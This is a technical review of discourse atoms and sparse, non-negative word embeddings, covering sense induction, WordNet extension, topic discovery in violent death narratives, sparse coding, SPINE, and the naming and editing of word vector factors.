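The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the word and its context are independent once the atom is known, so that p(w, c | a) = p(w | a) p(c | a). By Bayes' rule, p(w | a) is proportional to p(a | w) / p(a), and p(c | a) is proportional to p(a | c) / p(a). Multiplying by the prior p(a) cancels one of the two divisions by p(a). The remaining division keeps atoms that fit nearly every context from being chosen every time.

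Theorem 2 implies that a word's coefficients are proportional to how often it occurs in each sense, so Arora and colleagues use them to estimate p(a | w). For p(a | c), they use exp(v_a·v_c), where v_a is the atom and v_c is an average of the context's word vectors that gives less weight to frequent words. They estimate p(a) by averaging p(a | c) over randomly sampled contexts.

Suppose the code for "tie" has a coefficient of 0.6 on a sports atom and 0.3 on a clothing atom, and both atoms are equally common overall. In a sentence about a silk shirt, the context vector might have a dot product of 2 with the clothing atom and 0 with the sports atom. Multiplying each coefficient by the exponential of its dot product gives 0.3 × 7.4 = 2.2 for clothing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for sport. Clothing therefore gets a probability of 79 per cent, even though the word is twice as common in the context of sport.

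This estimate depends on the frequency-weighted version of the theory. If rare senses get more weight than their frequency implies, as in the early derivation with the logarithm, the coefficients overstate how often a word occurs in its rare senses.

The method represents each occurrence of a word by the average of the atoms, weighted by their probabilities, and compares two occurrences by the dot product of these averages. An occurrence that could belong to either of two senses therefore gets a vector between those of the two senses.

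### Tests against other methods and people

Arora and colleagues ran three tests. One was the word sense induction task from SemEval 2010, a competition for language-processing systems. For each ambiguous word, a system must group about 40 short texts by the sense in which they use the word. The standard scores are the V-measure, which tends to rise with the number of clusters, and the F-score, which tends to fall, so a fair comparison needs both. Arora and colleagues compared their results with the published results of three earlier methods, by Huang and colleagues (2012), Neelakantan and colleagues (2014) and Mu and colleagues (2017).

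| Method | Clusters | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse atoms | 2 | 6.1 | 58.55 |
| Discourse atoms | 3 | 7.4 | 55.75 |
| Discourse atoms | 4 | 9.9 | 51.85 |
| Discourse atoms | 5 | 11.5 | 46.38 |
| Mu and colleagues | 2 | 7.30 | 57.14 |
| Mu and colleagues | 5 | 14.50 | 44.07 |
| Huang and colleagues | not given | 10.60 | 38.05 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | not given | 9.00 | 47.26 |

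The atoms are competitive with earlier methods here but not clearly better. With both two and five clusters, they have a lower V-measure and a higher F-score than the method of Mu and colleagues. (The paper's text states the reverse for two clusters.) The atoms beat the method of Neelakantan and colleagues on both scores with four clusters and that of Huang and colleagues on both with five, but no single setting beats both of these methods on both scores.

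Another test used around 2,000 pairs of words in context, each with a reference score for how similar the two words are in meaning. Similarity scores from the atoms had a rank correlation of 0.652 with the reference scores. Plain skip-gram vectors, which ignore context, reached 0.622, and GloVe reached 0.573. Huang and colleagues reached 0.657, but they trained new sense vectors on the corpus, whereas the atoms come from ordinary word vectors. The atoms' gain of 0.03 over skip-gram is small for a method that uses context.

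Arora and colleagues designed their own test, the police lineup, which uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet. College students represented each sense by eight related words, taken mostly from definitions and example sentences. The tool sense of "axe", for example, became "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The system is given a word and a list of senses, some of which belong to other words, and must pick out the word's own senses. In the example for "bat", the true senses are the animal, the sports equipment and the movement of an eyelid, while the false ones include a lawsuit and a bird's bill.

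The algorithm finds the atoms for the word and for its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. For each atom, it scores every sense on the list and keeps the best two. It then returns the senses with the highest scores overall. When it returned four senses from a list of 20, 65 per cent of its picks were correct (precision) and it found 75 per cent of the true senses (recall). Random picks would have a precision of about 18 per cent, since each word has 3.5 senses on average, and a recall of 20 per cent. GloVe vectors scored 2.3 points lower in precision and 5.8 points lower in recall than the vectors from the random-walk model.

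Arora and colleagues also gave the test to graduate students in science and engineering at American universities, after telling them the average number of senses per word. The algorithm, whose only information about meaning is a table of vectors, did about as well as the non-native speakers, who had used or studied English for 7 to 10 years. But the score for each sense adds its similarity to the atom and its similarity to the word's own vector, so the precision and recall do not measure the atoms alone. Arora and colleagues added the word vector because 2,000 atoms are too few to represent all the senses in WordNet.

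### Atoms and dictionary senses

Adding more atoms does not solve the problem of coarseness. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found that the atoms become repetitive once there are more than a few thousand. They kept 2,000 atoms and instead narrowed each one separately for every word that uses it, a step they call sense purification. For a word and one of its atoms, the procedure looks for five words, including the word itself, whose vectors are close to each other and to the atom. It can separate two senses of "fox", the television channel Fox News and the film company 20th Century Fox.

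Khodak and colleagues used the procedure to build versions of WordNet in French and Russian. For each word, they looked up its English translations and took every WordNet sense of those translations as a candidate. For example, the French word "dalle" (a flagstone or slab) can be translated as "flag", so its candidates include senses unrelated to paving. They represented each candidate by a vector made from the translated words for the sense, its definition, its example sentences and related senses. They accepted a candidate if the dot product of this vector with the word's own vector was above a threshold.

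A candidate that falls short of the threshold only has to clear a lower one if it shares an atom with an accepted candidate and their purified word sets are similar. For "dalle", one sense of "flag" and the main sense of "slab" share an atom, and both have word sets about tiling. Another sense of "flag" shares that atom, but its word set contains the French words for "flame" and "pennant", so the atom alone would not have distinguished it from the paving-stone sense.

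Native speakers judged the candidates for 600 words in each language. Khodak and colleagues scored the results with an F-score that weights precision more heavily than recall. In French, a simple baseline that compares a word with the translations of each candidate scored 60.6. Their sense vectors raised this to 66.2 and the atoms to 68.4. WOLF, an existing French WordNet, scored 65.2. In Russian, the baseline scored 54.5, the sense vectors 64.5 and the atoms 65.2. Most of the gain came from the sense vectors, with the atoms adding 2.2 points in French and 0.7 in Russian.

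An earlier experiment by Arora and colleagues suggests another use in dictionary making. To find examples of a word's different senses, they scored sentences by how close they were to each of the word's atoms. The top sentences for "ring" included one about the algebraic structure, a sense missing from WordNet.

In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection. An atom comes with no explanation, so a person still has to look at its nearest words and guess what they have in common. To try to explain atoms automatically, Chang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. They pointed out that the columns of its decoder, the part that rebuilds the input, play the same role as discourse atoms. For a word in a sentence, their system took the five largest values in the sparse code, weighted them according to the sentence, and passed the result to a network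 that wrote a definition.

They used BLEU to score the definitions by their overlap with those in the Oxford dictionary. For words seen in training but used in new sentences, the system scored 40.0, compared with 33.8 for an earlier method that ignored context. For words not seen in training, it scored 12.4 and the earlier method 12.0. The system had learned to choose between definitions of familiar words, but it could hardly define a new word from its sparse code.

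### Topics in reports of violent deaths

Sociologists have used discourse atoms to find topics in text, a task that does not depend on dictionary senses. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2022) looked for topics in the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US public-health database. It held 568,262 narratives, based on police and coroners' reports, about 307,249 deaths between 2003 and 2017, mostly suicides and homicides. The researchers trained 200-dimensional word2vec vectors on the narratives and applied k-SVD, allowing at most five atoms per word.

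They tried between 15 and 2,000 atoms and settled on 225, far fewer than Arora and colleagues used for Wikipedia. They measured how similar the top 25 words of each atom were to each other, how little these lists overlapped between atoms, and how much of the variance in the word vectors the atoms explained. Beyond about 225 atoms, the lists overlapped much more and the variance explained rose only slowly. The 225 atoms explained 63 per cent of the variance.

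The method slides a window of ten terms along each narrative and computes the weighted average of the word vectors in each window. It then removes the direction most common to all the windows, which reflects the general language of the corpus, and assigns each window to its nearest atom, producing a sequence of topics for the narrative. Many of the atoms are easy to recognise. The top words of one are "unkempt", "messy", "disorganized" and "cluttered". Another has "sparked", "preceded", "triggered" and "precipitated", which the researchers labelled as causal language. Many of these themes are not covered by the database's coded fields.

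Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues also compared the atoms with a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. LDA's topics were uninterpretable until the researchers removed very common words, which the atoms did not require. The best LDA model, with 100 topics, scored 0.18 for coherence, against 0.58 for the atoms. This gap overstates the difference, because the coherence score is the average cosine similarity of a topic's top words, and an atom's top words are by definition those closest to a single direction. The researchers claim only that the two methods find different kinds of topic, and that LDA's are broader.

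Because atoms lie in the same space as words, the researchers could measure how close each topic was to a direction running from words such as "man" and "he" to words such as "woman" and "she". The topic closest to the female end was sedatives and pain medication, and the topic of rifles and shotguns was third closest to the male end. Across all 225 topics, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how much more often the topic occurred in narratives about female victims. Both measures come from the same narratives, so the correlation is not independent evidence about violent deaths. It does show that an atom's position in the vector space matches how its topic is used in the text, which is the assumption behind reading atoms as topics.

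People still have to name the atoms. In *Talk of Family*, a study that applied the same method to interview transcripts, two researchers independently labelled each atom from its 25 closest words and settled disagreements by discussion.

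## Turning dense word vectors into sparse, overcomplete and non-negative ones

Work on discourse atoms focused mainly on the atoms themselves. But a word's sparse code is also a vector, with one coordinate for each atom, and it can replace the original word vector in other programs. Between 2012 and 2019, several groups built word vectors of this kind. They wanted coordinates that people could interpret, and they wanted the vectors to work at least as well as classifier inputs as dense ones, in which almost every coordinate is non-zero. Faruqui and colleagues also expected sparse codes to suit the statistical language-processing systems of 2015, which still relied mostly on discrete features that were zero for most words.

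### Non-negative factors of co-occurrence statistics

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed an early method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), in 2012. It works directly on a large table in which each row records how strongly a word is associated with each context. NNSE applies sparse coding to the rows, with an ℓ1 penalty and non-negative coefficients. Each atom is a pattern of contexts, and a word's code gives the amount of each pattern in its row.

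Non-negative codes are easier to read because people usually describe things by the properties they have. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Pittsburgh, which someone might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. When psychologists have asked volunteers to list the properties of a word, the combined list has usually contained only 20 to 30.

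Negative coefficients also let atoms cancel each other out. Suppose a dictionary has an atom for animals, (1, 0), and one for livestock, (0.8, 0.6), and the vector for "tractor" is (0, 1). Negative coefficients allow the vector to be rebuilt as 1.67 times livestock minus 1.33 times animals, but this describes a tractor as livestock with the animals taken away. With non-negative coefficients, the closest approximation is 0.6 times livestock, which leaves 64 per cent of the squared length unexplained. The error stays high until the dictionary learns an atom closer to (0, 1), perhaps one for farm machinery. Non-negative codes therefore need more atoms, at least n + 1 to reach every direction in n dimensions.

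Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, ran NNSE on a table of positive PMI values (PMI with every negative value set to zero) computed from a billion words of Wikipedia. Memory limited the table to the 40,000 most frequent words. NNSE reduced each row of 40,000 numbers to a code of 300, about 33 of them non-zero, so the codes are sparse and non-negative but not overcomplete. On three lists of word pairs, the codes agreed with human similarity ratings better than the full rows did, but their accuracy on analogies was only 28.6 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for the full rows.

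### Sparse coding of existing vectors

Faruqui and colleagues avoided the large table by starting from word vectors that others had already trained. Their method A applies sparse coding with an ℓ1 penalty and replaces each word's dense vector x with its sparse code a. They used four sets of dense vectors. GloVe and skip-gram had 300 dimensions each, the Global Context vectors of Huang and colleagues had 50, and a multilingual set had 48.

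Ordinary gradient descent works poorly here because its small steps keep moving a coefficient around zero without leaving it at exactly zero. Faruqui and colleagues instead used regularised dual averaging, which keeps, for each coefficient, the average of all the gradients of the reconstruction error so far. A negative average means that raising the coefficient would usually have reduced the error. If the average lies between −λ and λ, the method sets the coefficient to exactly zero. Otherwise, it gives the coefficient the opposite sign to the average and a size proportional to the amount by which the average's magnitude exceeds λ. With λ = 0.5, an average of −0.4 gives zero, and an average of −0.9 gives a positive coefficient proportional to 0.4. Faruqui and colleagues combined this method with AdaGrad, which gives each coefficient its own step size based on its past gradients.

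They tried three values of λ and two dictionary sizes, 10 and 20 times the original number of dimensions. For each set of vectors, they kept the combination that did best on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs with human ratings, among those that set at least 90 per cent of the coordinates to zero.

Method B produces vectors that contain only zeros and ones, like the yes-or-no features in older systems. Finding the best binary codes directly is an NP-hard problem, with about 100 million unknowns for 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms. Faruqui and colleagues instead learned non-negative codes, using the same optimiser but setting any negative coefficient to zero, and then replaced every non-zero coefficient with 1.

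They tested the vectors on seven tasks. One was SimLex-999, which measures how well the cosine similarities of word pairs agree with human ratings. For the other six, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Five of these were text classification tasks, with each text represented by the average of its word vectors. The classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews, the type of a question, and which of two similar newsgroups a text came from, for three pairs such as baseball and hockey. In the sixth, it predicted how a three-word phrase divides, as in "(blood pressure) medicine" or "local (phone company)". The table shows the average score over the seven tasks.

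| Original vectors | Dimensions | New dimensions | Zeros | Original | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 75.9 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

(The paper gives an average of 76.2 for the original GloVe vectors, but the seven scores average 75.9.) Over the four sets, method A gained 4.2 points on average and method B gained 4.8. Replacing the coefficients with ones did not lower the scores overall, which suggests that the classifiers relied mainly on which atoms a word has rather than how much of each.

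These codes have many non-zero values despite their high percentages of zeros. With 91 per cent zeros, a code of 3,000 coordinates still has about 270 non-zero values, almost as many as the 300 in the original GloVe vector. The multilingual codes have about 67, more than the original 48. Arora and colleagues allowed five atoms per word. The Global Context codes are sparser, with an average of about 10 non-zero values, but some words have far denser codes, and in one example three animal words had 102 active coordinates in common.

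### Better features or just more of them

The gains could mean that the new coordinates capture meaning better, or only that a linear classifier does better with ten times as many inputs. The codes have an advantage that does not depend on meaning. Because x is close to Da, any linear classifier with weights w on the dense vectors has a near-equivalent with weights Dᵀw on the codes. The reverse is not true, because the code is a nonlinear function of x.

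For example, suppose one dense coordinate runs from −1 for "terrible" to 1 for "superb", and neutral words are near 0. A review that contains both "terrible" and "superb" averages to 0 on this coordinate, like a review with no opinions. A non-negative code can represent praise and criticism with separate atoms, so the average keeps both, and a linear classifier can add them to detect strong opinions. Any nonlinear expansion of the vectors, even one with random directions, could have this kind of advantage. Faruqui and colleagues did not test a random expansion of the same size, so their results can't fully separate the two explanations.

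Most of the evidence suggests that the extra coordinates produced the gains. Almost all of the improvement was on the six tasks with a trained classifier, where method A raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points. On SimLex-999, which uses the vectors as they are, the average gain was less than half a point. Method A raised the scores of the GloVe and Global Context vectors there, but lowered those of the skip-gram vectors from 43.6 to 41.7 and the multilingual vectors from 28.7 to 28.1. The shortest vectors also gained the most. The two sets with about 50 dimensions improved by 5.3 and 6.7 points overall, while the 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors gained less than 1.5.

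Faruqui and colleagues tried two simple ways of making the vectors sparse without adding dimensions. One replaced each coordinate with 1 if it was positive and 0 if not, and the other kept only the sign of the large coordinates. These averaged 69.0 and 69.8 over all tasks, compared with 71.0 for the dense vectors and 75.2 for method A. The researchers also varied the size of the GloVe dictionary from 1 to 20 times the original number of dimensions. Performance rose steadily up to 10 times and then began to fall.

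Sun and colleagues studied the same question without classifiers. They applied Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding to vectors from CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. They compared the results with vectors from their own method, Sparse CBOW, which learns sparse vectors directly from text by adding an ℓ1 penalty to CBOW's training objective.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Zeros | Analogies | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | Rare words |
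|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 300 | 0% | 73.6 | 67.2 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Sparse coding of CBOW | 300 | 88% | 28.7 | 59.9 | 30.4 | 38.8 |
| Sparse coding of CBOW | 3,000 | 96% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| Sparse CBOW | 300 | 90% | 70.1 | 68.3 | 44.5 | 42.3 |

Sparse coding with 300 atoms lost more than half of the analogies that the original vectors got right. Increasing the dictionary to 3,000 atoms recovered most of them, but the sparse vectors still did slightly worse than the originals on average. The analogy task has no trained classifier to use the extra coordinates, so the larger dictionary mostly made up for what sparsity had lost.

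Sparse CBOW lost much less with the same 300 dimensions and about 30 non-zero values per word. It averaged 56.3 over the four tests, against 56.2 for CBOW, and scored clearly higher on SimLex-999. Sparsity therefore need not lower scores much if training includes it from the start. Sun and colleagues suggest that sparse coding loses information because it is a separate step that does not account for the original prediction task.

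### SPINE's autoencoder

Subramanian and colleagues also started from trained vectors, but they replaced sparse coding with a small neural network. Their method, SPINE, is an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has one hidden layer, and the values in that layer are the new word vector. For a word vector x, the network computes

z = f(xW_e + b_e)

x̃ = zW_o + b_o

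The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a code z with one value for each of 1,000 hidden units. The second line is the decoder, which produces x̃, a reconstruction of x. Each row of the matrix W_o is a dictionary atom, and b_e and b_o are learned constants. The function f is a capped ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so every value in the code lies between 0 and 1.

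They trained SPINE separately on GloVe and word2vec vectors with 300 dimensions, using 15,000 of the most frequent words and keeping another 2,000 for choosing the settings. During training, they added random noise to each input, a technique known as denoising. This made the codes 6 per cent sparser for a similar reconstruction error. The network minimises the sum of three losses:

1. The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖x − x̃‖² over all words.
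2. The average sparsity loss is Σ max(0, ρ_h − ρ*)², summed over the hidden units, where ρ_h is the average value of unit h over all words and ρ* is a target, which they set to 0.15.
3. The partial sparsity loss is the average over all words of Σ z_h(1 − z_h), again summed over the hidden units.

The average sparsity loss penalises units whose average value across words is above 0.15, to keep them from being active for too many words. But a unit could avoid this penalty by having a value of 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse. The partial sparsity loss therefore penalises values between 0 and 1. For a value of 0.15, the loss is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, while for 0 or 1 it is zero. The loss is therefore lower if the unit has a value of 1 for 15 per cent of words and 0 for the rest. Adding it made the GloVe codes 22 per cent sparser and the word2vec codes 67 per cent sparser,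 for a similar reconstruction error.

If every value were 0 or 1 and every unit met its target, a word would have at most 150 active units on average out of 1,000, so SPINE codes are not very sparse either. The partial sparsity loss pushes values above 0.5 towards 1 and values below 0.5 towards 0, so the codes tend to be close to binary, like those of method B. A word can still have values in between if reconstruction requires them.

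Subramanian and colleagues also tried an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, but to get units whose top words were equally coherent, they had to set the penalty so high that the reconstruction became poor. They point out that ℓ1 does not depend on how the active values are distributed over the units. Suppose there are four words and two units, and each word has one active unit with a value of 1. The ℓ1 penalty is 4 whether one unit is active for all four words or each unit is active for two. With a target of 0.5, the average sparsity loss is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it favours units that distinguish between words.

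Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, raise another problem. ℓ1 and online dictionary learning select features unstably when the features come in groups. If two atoms point in almost the same direction, the ℓ1 penalty is the same whether one has a coefficient of 2 or each has a coefficient of 1, so a small change in the data can change which atoms a word appears to have.

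### What an encoder changes

An encoder replaces the search for each word's code with a fixed calculation. For a new word vector, SPINE multiplies by a 300 × 1,000 matrix, which takes 300,000 multiplications, then does one addition for each unit and applies the cap. With the same numbers of atoms and dimensions, the search that Zhang and colleagues used takes up to 500 steps. Each step compares the current reconstruction with x and adjusts every coefficient, which takes up to 600,000 multiplications, so the whole search takes up to 300 million.

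The encoder also reduces the number of values to learn. Sparse coding of 15,000 words with 1,000 atoms requires finding 15 million coefficients, most of which end up at zero. SPINE instead computes the coefficients with 301,000 encoder weights, which also work for words that were not in the training data. Training is simpler too, because gradient descent can adjust the encoder and the decoder together.

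The drawback is that each hidden unit's value depends only on x, not on the values of the other units. In a search, by contrast, once one atom has accounted for part of x, less remains for other atoms that point in a similar direction, so their coefficients fall.

A single-layer encoder can't always compute the best sparse code. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the best code for (1.2, 0) uses only the first atom and the best code for (0, 1.6) uses only the second, so the third atom's coefficient should be 0 for both. The point halfway between them is (0.6, 0.8), the third atom itself, so the third atom's coefficient there should be 1. But a hidden unit's input is a linear function of the vector plus a constant. If that input is zero or less at two points, it is also zero or less halfway between them, and the unit stays off. No encoder weights can therefore give the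 right code for all three vectors.

SPINE's different losses, and the criterion its developers used to choose its settings, are more likely reasons for any advantage than the expressiveness of neural networks. Subramanian and colleagues attribute SPINE's success to that expressiveness, which they contrast with the linear factorisation in earlier methods. But both approaches rebuild x as a linear combination of atoms, and the code in sparse coding is also a nonlinear function of x. With the same dictionary and the same penalty, an exact search always finds a code at least as good as the encoder's.

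### Downstream results

Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original vectors and those of Faruqui and colleagues, this time with 1,000 dimensions for both sparse methods. They tried logistic regression and two other kinds of classifier on each of the same six classification tasks. The averages below come from their scores for the individual tasks. Word similarity is the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353, multiplied by 100.

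| Source vectors | Measure | Original | Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Average accuracy on six tasks | 79.0 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| GloVe | Word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| word2vec | Average accuracy on six tasks | 81.4 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| word2vec | Word similarity | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

Subramanian and colleagues' conclusion that SPINE does significantly better on most tasks holds for GloVe, where SPINE beat the original vectors on all six classification tasks. With word2vec, it beat them on only three, and the vectors of Faruqui and colleagues had the highest average accuracy. Some of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. For example, the task of telling IBM newsgroup posts from Mac ones has 777 test documents, so an accuracy of around 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

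Faruqui and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best word similarity scores, while Subramanian and colleagues chose the ones that made each unit's top words most coherent by an automatic measure. Subramanian and colleagues considered only settings that kept the reconstruction error below a limit. Volunteers found SPINE's units much easier to interpret than those of Faruqui and colleagues.

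Making word vectors easier to interpret can make them less useful to classifiers. With 2,000 or more hidden units, SPINE's units became more coherent, but the classifiers did much worse. With 500 units, coherence fell. Subramanian and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which each word has its own unit. Every unit would then be perfectly clear, but the code would no longer show that any two words are related.

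Later tests by other researchers found smaller benefits. *Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) compared both sparse methods with 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors on the six classification tasks, using the best of three kinds of classifier for each task. On average, SPINE scored 2.0 points below the dense vectors. Faruqui and colleagues' method scored about 0.65 points above them, compared with gains of 4.9 points in their own test and about 2 in the SPINE comparison. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this decline, but it fits the earlier finding that longer dense vectors gain less from extra coordinates.

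Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to medical text in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*. They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on more than 6 billion tokens of research articles, then turned the vectors of the 20,000 most frequent words into sparse ones with 1,000 dimensions. They report that the sparse vectors were far more interpretable than the dense ones and preserved their performance on classification tasks.

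### Sparse vectors learned directly from text

Like Murphy and colleagues, some researchers learned sparse vectors without starting from dense ones. In *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2014) arranged the coordinates in a hierarchy, an idea they took from linguistic research on word meaning. They also developed an optimiser fast enough to apply the method to a corpus of billions of words.

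Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, kept word2vec's skip-gram training but set any negative coordinates to zero after each update. An update that pushed too many coordinates below zero at once could change a word's meaning abruptly, so they reduced the step size until fewer than 1 in 60 coordinates would fall below zero or the step reached a minimum size.

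This method has no sparsity penalty, but its training objective favours zeros. Luo and colleagues gave each word a single vector, used for it both as a centre word and as a neighbour. Skip-gram lowers the dot product of randomly paired words. For non-negative vectors, the dot product cannot go below zero, and it equals zero only if the two words share no active coordinates.

Luo and colleagues trained their 300-dimensional vectors on a small corpus and compared them with skip-gram on three lists of word pairs. Their vectors' correlations with human ratings were 71.7, 57.2 and 56.7, against 67.4, 50.5 and 52.6 for skip-gram. However, their vectors' performance fell more sharply than skip-gram's at 200 or 400 dimensions. They suggest that the number of dimensions matters more when each dimension represents something specific, much as the number of clusters matters in clustering.

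Panigrahi and colleagues built their own vectors, called Word2Sense, from a topic model. For each word, they treated all the words that appear within five places of it as one document. They then used latent Dirichlet allocation to find 3,000 topics in these documents and merged similar ones, which left 2,250. Each word's vector gives the share of each topic in its contexts, so its coordinates are non-negative. They kept only the 75 largest shares and rescaled them to add up to 1. The whole process took five hours on one multicore processor for 3.5 billion words of text and a vocabulary of about 255,000 words.

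The three largest coordinates for "tie" correspond to knots and ropes, clothing, and sports results. No discourse atom clearly matched the first, the physical act of tying. Panigrahi and colleagues also extended the method to choose a sense in context and ran the same word sense induction test as Arora and colleagues. Their method scored higher than the discourse atoms on both measures, with two clusters and five.

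Limiting each word to 75 topics lowered performance on at least one task. Panigrahi and colleagues used the vectors to detect when one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The average precision was 0.751 with the limit and 0.791 without it.

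## Naming, inspecting and editing word vectors through their factors

Zhang and colleagues learned a dictionary to see what individual word vectors contain, whereas most groups that built sparse word vectors wanted better inputs for other programs. Zhang's group called the dictionary's atoms word factors, gave them names such as "medical" and "superlative", and used the named factors to describe words, compare training corpora and turn one word into another. They worked with vectors from GloVe, fastText and both versions of word2vec, and most of their examples come from GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

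### Learning and naming the factors

Zhang and colleagues used FISTA to find the non-negative codes for their 1,000 factors. This algorithm repeatedly adjusts the coefficients slightly to improve the reconstruction, subtracts a fixed amount from each, and sets any that become negative to zero.

Words were drawn for training in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. A word that makes up one in every thousand words of text would come up about 20,000 times during training, and a one-in-a-million word about 20 times. The factors therefore fit common words best.

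To name a factor, they multiply its coefficient in each word, called its activation, by the word's frequency. They then take the top words that together supply 20 per cent of the total, usually up to 200 words, and look for what these have in common. Factor 337 has about 70 such words, including "strongest", "funniest" and "worst", and all are superlatives. Factor 674 has about 120, mostly words like "nationalism" and "liberalism", so they name it "ideology", but the list also includes "slavery", "vegetarianism" and "promoted". The other 80 per cent of a factor's weighted activation comes from words that are not used to name it.

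Zhang and colleagues also plotted some factors on words they chose themselves. The "female" factor was zero for all the male words and high for the female ones. The "profession" factor was large for "poet" and "lawyer" but zero or very small for "poem" and "law". For 12 named factors, the similarity to the nearest word ranged from 0.56 (the "female" factor and "dowager") to 0.80 (the "fruit" factor and "peaches"), so the factors are not simply copies of particular words.

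Zhang and colleagues could not identify a meaning for some of the factors, which by their own judgement made up fewer than 10 per cent of the total. Some of these were weakly active for more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped rare words or common words regardless of meaning. The researchers suspect that sampling words by frequency caused some of them, and that others would make sense with more effort. They did not ask outside readers to interpret the factors or set a rule for what counts as a clear meaning.

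### Grouping factors that occur together

Several factors can have similar meanings. For example, there is a whole group for the past tense. Zhang and colleagues found such groups automatically from how often factors are active in the same words:

1. For each pair of factors, they multiply the two activations in every word, weight the products by word frequency and add them up. They then divide by the overall size of each factor's activations, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
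2. For each factor, they keep only its few strongest links to other factors, which turns the dictionary into a network.
3. They apply spectral clustering. This builds a matrix from the network, called the normalised Laplacian, and takes its first k eigenvectors, where k is the number of groups. Each factor then has k coordinates, and factors with strong links to each other get similar ones.
4. They divide the factors into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

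For example, suppose one factor has activations of 2, 1 and 0 on three equally common words, and another has 1, 1 and 0. Their link is 3/(√5 × √2), or about 0.95. A third factor with activations of 0, 0 and 3 has a link of 0 with both.

The eigenvectors make the last step, k-means, easier. Ulrike von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) illustrates this with points drawn from four clusters on a line. The first four eigenvectors contain all the information about the clusters, so k-means finds the clusters easily.

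The links could put factors with the same meaning in different groups, because the ℓ1 penalty may select only one of two nearly parallel factors for each word, and the two would then rarely be active together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes only one of several similar factors is active, but found that similar factors generally have stronger links than others.

### What the factors show about individual words

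Zhang and colleagues describe the four main factors of the vector for "apple" as technology, fruit, dessert and organism. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), who later extended the method to BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, put the shares at 22 per cent for mobile devices and IT, 16 per cent for fruit, 11 per cent for organism and 9 per cent for dessert. The other 42 per cent belongs to factors they do not name. Three of the four named factors concern the fruit, so a sense can have several factors, just as it can have several discourse atoms.

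Vectors for country names often combine a general country factor with one for the particular country. The vector for "china" has the country factor and another whose top words are mostly Chinese provinces and cities. It also has a "ware" factor, with top words such as "pottery", "bowl" and "porcelain", because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china".

Factors can also represent grammar. The vector for "won" combines a "past tense" factor with factors for "match", "award" and "sports". The vector for "so" has a German factor, whose top words include "doch", "aber" and "ich". Zhang and colleagues think that the training text included some German, in which "so" is also a word.

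Zhang and colleagues also used the factors to find differences between training corpora. In the Common Crawl vectors, "king" has a large "bedding" factor, whose top words include "mattress", "pillow" and "bed". This makes sense because "king" is a bed size. GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia have no such factor for "king". To check the explanation, they counted how often "king" appears near other words in Wikipedia. On average, it appeared with the top 100 words of the "royal" factor more than 30 times as often as with those of the "bedding" factor, so the bed size is rare in Wikipedia. It is probably more common in Common Crawl, but they did not report the same ratio for that corpus.

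The fastText method builds a word's vector partly from vectors for the short sequences of letters in it. In its vectors, "sing" has an unusually high activation on a factor named "present tense". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the letters "ing". Since "sing" is a present-tense verb, their explanation only works if the factor mostly represents forms that end in "-ing", such as "walking". They did not test the explanation, for example by checking whether "ring" and "king" also have the factor.

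### Adding and removing factors

If a factor's name is accurate, adding the factor to a word's vector should change the word's meaning in a predictable way. Zhang and colleagues tested this by multiplying a factor by 4, adding it to a word's vector and finding the word nearest to the sum. They scaled the factors because each has a length of 1, while the word vectors have an average length of about 7.2.

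| Edit | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| good + 4 × superlative | best |
| king + 4 × female | queen |
| Italy + 4 × national | Italian |
| unwise + 4 × negative prefix | prudent |
| hospital + 4 × vehicle | ambulance |
| soldier − 4 × military | man |
| dancers − 4 × profession | dance |
| kindle − 4 × book | ipad |

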